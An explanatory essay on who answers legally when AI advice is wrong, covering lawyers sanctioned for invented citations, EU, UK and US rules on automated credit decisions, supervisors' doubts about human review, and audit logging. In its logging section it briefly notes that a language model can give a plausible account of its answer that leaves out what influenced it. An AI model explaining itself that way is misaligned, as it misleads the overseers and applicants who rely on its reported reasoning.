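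The same reasoning would be more troubling at a bank. A bank might tell its loan officers to verify every recommendation, train them all, and then allow them two minutes per file. If a regulator or court gave the bank credit for the policy without considering the time limit, the officer would be in the position Elish describes. The High Court's demand for "effective" measures guards against this better than requiring only that a policy exist.

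The suppliers of the AI also went unpenalised in every lawyer's case, as Elish would expect. In one 2026 appeal, *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer had used a tool from Westlaw, a long-established legal publisher, and the court warned that errors remain possible even with products from trusted companies. But all these cases were proceedings to discipline lawyers, in which a judge cannot penalise a software company. They are little evidence of whether a lawyer could later recover the loss from the supplier.

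Employees in most other jobs seldom have to pay when a case goes to court, because their employer pays, but they can still lose a bonus or their job. In one English case, a police officer asked Microsoft's chatbot to write a victim's statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the force moved the officer off frontline duty. This became public only because the Court of Appeal criticised the statement. If crumple zones, where a worker takes the blame for an automated system's failure, are common, most cases are probably recorded in personnel files rather than court judgments.

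### How much checking it is fair to demand

Courts would reply to Elish that lawyers had a duty to verify long before AI. Burges Salmon's *Professional conduct and AI* says the English cases would raise serious conduct issues even if no one had used AI. Checking that a case exists is also cheap. Hicks describes a free service from the Free Law Project that looks up a citation among more than 18 million, and software developers can use it to check a whole brief at once.

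Citations will still need checking as models improve. If a tool invents one citation in 1,000 and the errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, chance of containing at least one fake. A firm that files 500 such briefs a year should expect about ten to contain one.

A real citation may still not support the argument, and a lawyer has to read the case to find out. If looking up a citation takes one minute and reading a decision takes ten, the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* would have needed 45 minutes to find the fake cases and several more hours to read the real ones. Bird and Laird think many clients would be surprised to pay a solicitor to recheck a barrister's citations, and doubt that legal aid would cover it. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that another court has set aside, or concede points the client did not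 need to give up. These mistakes are harder to notice than an invented case, and spotting an unnecessary concession takes a lawyer who knows the client's case.

Lawyers' duty to verify AI output, which they can meet with little effort, therefore doesn't transfer easily to other work. A loan officer can't look up whether an applicant will repay, and a radiologist often can't confirm a finding without further tests, so they have to weigh the AI's judgment against their own. Mock jurors tend to blame such professionals less when they agreed with the AI. But relying on ChatGPT didn't excuse the lawyers in *Mata*, who could have found out in minutes that the cases it cited were fake.

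### Disputes and harms that courts do not see

Fake citations dominate the case law partly because they are easy to catch. The opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes in every filing, and the judge can look up the cited cases. When software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant usually gets no explanation and may not know that software was involved. Mobley saw a pattern only after more than 100 rejections.

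Even people who know about a decision rarely challenge it. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal its refusals, and that more than 90% of those appeals succeed. By those figures, 10,000 refusals lead to about 20 appeals, of which at least 18 succeed, and the other 9,980 refusals go untested. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all refusals could be far below 90%, but it can't be worked out from the appeals alone.

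Many disputes end in a private settlement, as Deloitte's did, and companies have good reason to settle cases they expect to lose, so the published rulings may underrepresent the clearest failures. Evidence can also stay private during a lawsuit. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the data from its bias tests of its software, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The data is privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results in their own work, so the applicants will have to measure any bias some other way.

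## Laws and supervisory rules on who must answer

Most legal duties concerning AI advice fall on organisations, and the employee who makes the final decision has few legal duties to anyone but the employer. Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a €20,000 loan. A vendor's software gives her a score of 580, below the bank's cut-off of 600, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. The rules differ between the EU, the UK and the US, but together they cover everyone involved.

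| Who | Owes what | To whom | Under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Software that staff can understand and override, with instructions and technical records | The bank and regulators | EU AI Act |
| Vendor, if its score in effect decides | An explanation and a way to contest the score | The applicant | EU data protection law |
| Bank | Competent reviewers, monitoring, and notice that it uses AI | Regulators and the applicant | EU AI Act |
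| Bank | Reasons for the refusal | The applicant | US credit law |
| Senior manager | Reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules | The regulator | UK senior managers regime |
| Loan officer | Skill and care | The employer and, in the UK, the regulator | Employment contract, UK conduct rules |
| Applicant | Truthful answers | The bank | The loan application |

### When the score is itself the decision

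Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank may still automate the decision if a law authorises it, the applicant explicitly consents, or automation is necessary for the contract. If the bank relies on consent or the contract, the applicant can give her side, contest the result and demand that a person step in.

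In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's highest court made it harder for banks to avoid the rule by having an officer confirm each refusal, which the word "solely" seems to allow. A lender had refused an applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

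The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, said it had decided nothing. Under the judgment, an agency in SCHUFA's position must qualify for one of the Article 22 exceptions and must give the applicant an explanation.

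The court did not define how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". A lender that refuses 98% of low scorers probably relies strongly on the score, but one that refuses 60% may not. A court couldn't decide this from the rate of agreement alone, because even a careful officer will rarely depart from an accurate score. It would also have to examine how the officer reviews cases.

### What a real review consists of

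Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, rubber-stamping a decision does not count as reviewing it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK now has a similar test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

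The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for software that detects fraud. Under Article 14, the vendor must design such software so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it
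- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the bank to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, tell applicants that the system is used in decisions about them, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not place these duties on the loan officer. The vendor or the bank can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach.

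These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other listed uses. Even then, the Act will not specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. A bank could train its officers, give them an override button and document everything, and the officers could still miss most of the software's mistakes.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives applicants for consumer loans a right to an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. Applicants therefore don't have to prove that the loan officer merely approved the automated result. The directive doesn't cover mortgages.

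The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, has the most practical definition of meaningful oversight. The June 2026 consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes oversight as meaningful if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". An officer who sees only the score and a "confirm" button lacks the ability. An officer who needs a manager's signature to override the software's result, but not to accept it, has limited authority. An officer whose bonus depends on files per hour has little incentive.

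### If the vendor's software was defective

Suppose the applicant scored 580 because the software had mixed up her records with someone else's. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

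But the directive would not help this applicant, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, not refused loans. It would help a patient injured because diagnostic software missed a tumour. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made other claims easier to prove, but it dropped the proposal in 2025.

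The applicant still has a claim under the GDPR if the bank or the vendor harmed her by breaking data protection rules. The bank may also recover its losses from the vendor if their contract allows it. Neither route makes the vendor liable just because its score was wrong, since even a well-made model will wrongly reject some people who would have repaid.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

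American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but a lender must explain a refusal whether a person or a machine made it. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender must state the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

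With a simple points system, the lender can work out the reasons. One method that the official commentary accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed:

| Factor | Applicant | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Debt relative to income | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 16 | 1 |

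Here the lender would name payment history and debt. Complex models are harder to explain because their factors interact. Suppose a model refuses only people who have both high debts and a new job. A refused applicant would have got the loan if either fact had been different, so no calculation can identify one of them as the main reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule, wrote in 2022 that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons.

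The commentary also covers lenders that use both software and people. If the applicant was refused because of her score, the reasons given must come from the factors in the score. If her score fell into a grey zone and an officer then refused her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. A bank therefore needs to know whether the refusal was based on the score or on the officer's review. An officer who confirms a low score and then writes "unstable employment" in the file, when the model never considered employment, would give the applicant a false reason.

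US law also treats credit agencies differently than the SCHUFA judgment does. A lender that refuses an applicant because of an agency's report must tell them that the agency did not make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it.

### The senior manager's share

In the UK, regulators can hold a named executive responsible for what happened to the application. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but must prove that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

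A case that did not involve AI gives some idea of what those steps include. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. He had not made sure the bank had enough evidence that its supplier was ready to run the platform. An executive who accepts an AI vendor's assurances without checking them could face the same criticism.

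British regulators have chosen to apply rules like these to AI instead of writing new ones. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans no AI-specific rules, according to Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector*. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that respondents to an earlier consultation supported this approach, saying that the senior managers regime and firms' existing governance were sufficient for AI.

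What counts as a reasonable step for AI remains unclear. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance on this by the end of the year. The FCA has since published findings on good practice in firms' use of AI, but Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* that they do little to clarify what the FCA expects. A manager who doesn't know what the regulator wants may ask for more sign-offs by loan officers, since these at least leave a record.

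US supervisors have focused on the model. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that told banks to have models, including those bought from vendors, reviewed by qualified people who had not built them. The reviewers were to challenge a model's assumptions, compare its predictions with outcomes, and keep checking it in use. In April 2026, US regulators replaced the guidance with a version that leaves out generative AI and AI agents. The new version therefore covers the software that scored the applicant, but not a language model that summarised her file for the officer.

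### Why supervisors doubt the person in the loop

In May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the FSB said that having people check individual outputs does not adequately manage the risks of generative AI. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that the officials want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they did before using AI.

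The following month, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, gave a reason that concerns AI agents. In *Agents of change* (2026), she expects finance to operate more autonomously and at greater speed and scale, and she considers it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. She adds that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that more sophisticated accountability frameworks may be needed. She also raises the possibility of a market-wide kill switch for trading.

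Banks and insurers had made a similar point at meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do, and less on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. These firms have a financial interest in that view, because they would save money if supervisors asked for fewer human checks. They may still be right, and the trials with doctors also showed that people miss many errors in AI advice.

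The FSB has not given up on human oversight. Its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, includes it among 12 voluntary practices and asks for supervision in proportion to an application's risk, complexity and autonomy, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The June draft lists several forms of oversight, which a lender could use as follows:

| Form | In lending |
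|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | An officer approves every decision |
| Human-on-the-loop | An officer steps in when the AI has low confidence |
| AI-in-the-loop | Software alerts an officer to unusual decisions |
| Human-in-command | Managers decide which loans the AI may handle, and within what limits |
| Kill switch | Staff can stop the system |
| Contestability | A refused applicant can appeal to a person |

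These forms of review require very different amounts of staff time. Suppose a large lender's software refuses 3,000 applications a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every refusal would take 750 hours a day, or 100 officers working seven and a half hours each. If 2% of refused applicants appeal, reviewing only the appeals would take 15 hours, or two officers. A lender that claims to review every refusal with ten officers can spend an average of only a minute and a half on each.

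Appeals also bring in new information, because an applicant can point out that the missed payments belong to someone else. But many people with good cases never appeal, as the American health insurance lawsuits suggest, so a lender that relies on appeals alone will leave many errors uncorrected.

The FSB draft suggests requiring AI agents to get human approval for high-risk actions or for payments above a certain amount, and letting them take other actions within fixed limits. Machines may do most of the monitoring, but the firm and its staff remain accountable. In effect, supervisors are shifting human judgment from individual cases to the design of the process.

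### Green's case against human oversight rules

The legal scholar Ben Green made a more radical criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies, including the GDPR and a draft of the AI Act, and concluded that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Governments use algorithms for serious decisions even when they know that the algorithms can be inaccurate or biased.
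2. Policies treat human oversight as a protection against these flaws.
3. The protection works only if people can recognise bad advice and correct it.
4. The evidence shows that people can't do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, override right advice, and often do no better with explanations or training.
5. Human oversight therefore makes flawed algorithms look acceptable without making them safe.
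6. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing even though its maker kept the formula secret, partly because judges would receive warnings about the score's limits and could disagree with it. The court did not require evidence that judges can tell when such a score is wrong.

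Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review and reject the plan.

The fourth step holds best for routine checking by people who see the same information as the software, but it is too sweeping as a claim about all oversight. In some of the lending experiments, well-informed evaluators improved on the algorithm. Whether people can oversee an AI depends on the task, what they know and how good the AI is, so a law based on the assumption that they always can, or that they never can, is unjustified.

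The fifth step depends on what would happen without the oversight rule. If a government agency would otherwise have to abandon a bad algorithm, the rule does harm by making the algorithm acceptable. If a bank would otherwise refuse people with no human involved, even a weak review may help a few of them. The second case seems more likely in lending, because Green wrote about governments and banks were using credit scores long before these laws.

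On the sixth step, the law has moved partly toward Green's position. The AI Act puts its duties on the vendor and the bank, and the UK regime extends responsibility to senior managers. Courts have mostly held companies responsible, or professionals who could easily have checked. None of this stops a bank from disciplining the loan officer.

### Can a bank show that its oversight works?

The best reply to Green's pessimism is the evidence he demands, which a bank can gather by testing its reviewers before it relies on them. It could plant errors in realistic files, as researchers did in the trials with doctors, and count how many wrong refusals the officers correct and how many right ones they overturn. If officers with the software do no better than the software alone, the bank can't honestly present their review as a safeguard against error.

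A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often officers catch errors. If they catch 24 of 40 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. Officers who know about the test will also be more alert than usual, and the result may not hold after the vendor updates the model. Even so, the test would be far better evidence than a training certificate.

Once the system is in use, the bank can study overrides. SR 11-7 recommended this in 2011 because frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, were often a sign that the model needed revising. The FSB draft also advises firms to learn from overrides, and to investigate staff who approve everything an AI agent recommends. It suggests rewarding the quality of people's oversight decisions, which might make good overrides more common. However, one Chinese lender got mixed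 results when it began to judge loan officers by defaults as well as volume.

Audits that only count overrides can backfire, because an officer who expects an investigation for agreeing too often can overturn a few recommendations at random. The bank also has to check whether the overrides were right. This is hardest for refusals, because the bank doesn't find out whether those applicants would have repaid. It could have a second officer judge a sample of refused files without seeing the score, or lend to a small random sample of people just below the cut-off and see how many repay.

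In May 2026, the officials' answer was to make someone responsible for the whole process. This addresses a problem that better officers can't fix. The bank, not the officer, chose the vendor, set the cut-off at 600 and decided how many files to review in a day, so it makes sense for the bank and its managers to answer for the results.

The Bank of England and the FSB are mainly concerned with keeping banks and the financial system sound. A bank that wrongly refuses thousands of creditworthy people loses some profit but is in no danger of failing. A lending process could therefore satisfy these supervisors and still treat applicants badly, unless consumer, data protection and discrimination rules also apply to it. Even if human review doesn't raise average accuracy, a right to appeal to a person has some value because it lets applicants explain unusual circumstances.

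### Owing an explanation without having the records

If the applicant challenges the refusal in the EU, she is entitled to an understandable explanation of how the credit agency used her data to reach its result. The EU's highest court ruled this in February 2025, in a case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A general description of the software or a mathematical formula is not enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome may help. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

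The AI Act also entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, unless another EU law already does. An official at the European Banking Authority wants bankers to always be able to tell customers and regulators how they are using AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

The bank may not be able to comply because, as Jankov and Piernot (2026) point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence. The bank, the software company, the cloud provider and the maker of the underlying model may each hold part of it. Companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings or the cut-off.

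A missing software version number alone can make a refusal impossible to reconstruct. Suppose an applicant is refused in March with a score of 580 and complains in September. The bank runs her March data through the software again and gets 611, which is a pass. The vendor may have improved the model since then, or the bank may have entered something wrongly in March. Without the old version and a log of changes, nobody can tell whether an error caused the refusal.

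Under the AI Act, vendors must build high-risk systems to keep logs automatically. Companies that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and banks must store them with the other records that financial law requires. For generative AI, the FSB draft also suggests recording each version of a prompt and the model's written reasoning. That reasoning may be incomplete evidence, because a language model can give a plausible explanation of its answer that leaves out what influenced it.

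Technical logs would still not show whether the officer's review was real. *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (Mustacchi, 2026) lists what a central bank should be able to reconstruct when AI has influenced its analysis: what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they identified, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. A lender could keep the same records for each refusal, and add how long the officer had the file open and what they thought before seeing the score.

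Much of the technical evidence belongs to the vendor, so the bank has to secure access before it signs the contract. The FSB draft recommends rights to information and audits, and notes that vendors generally don't write their standard model documents for financial firms. At the Bank of England's meetings, firms complained that negotiations were slow because AI vendors varied in how well they knew the rules banks must follow. Several suggested that the Bank of England bring the two industries together to agree minimum standards. That would help small lenders most, since they have little power to demand better terms on their own.
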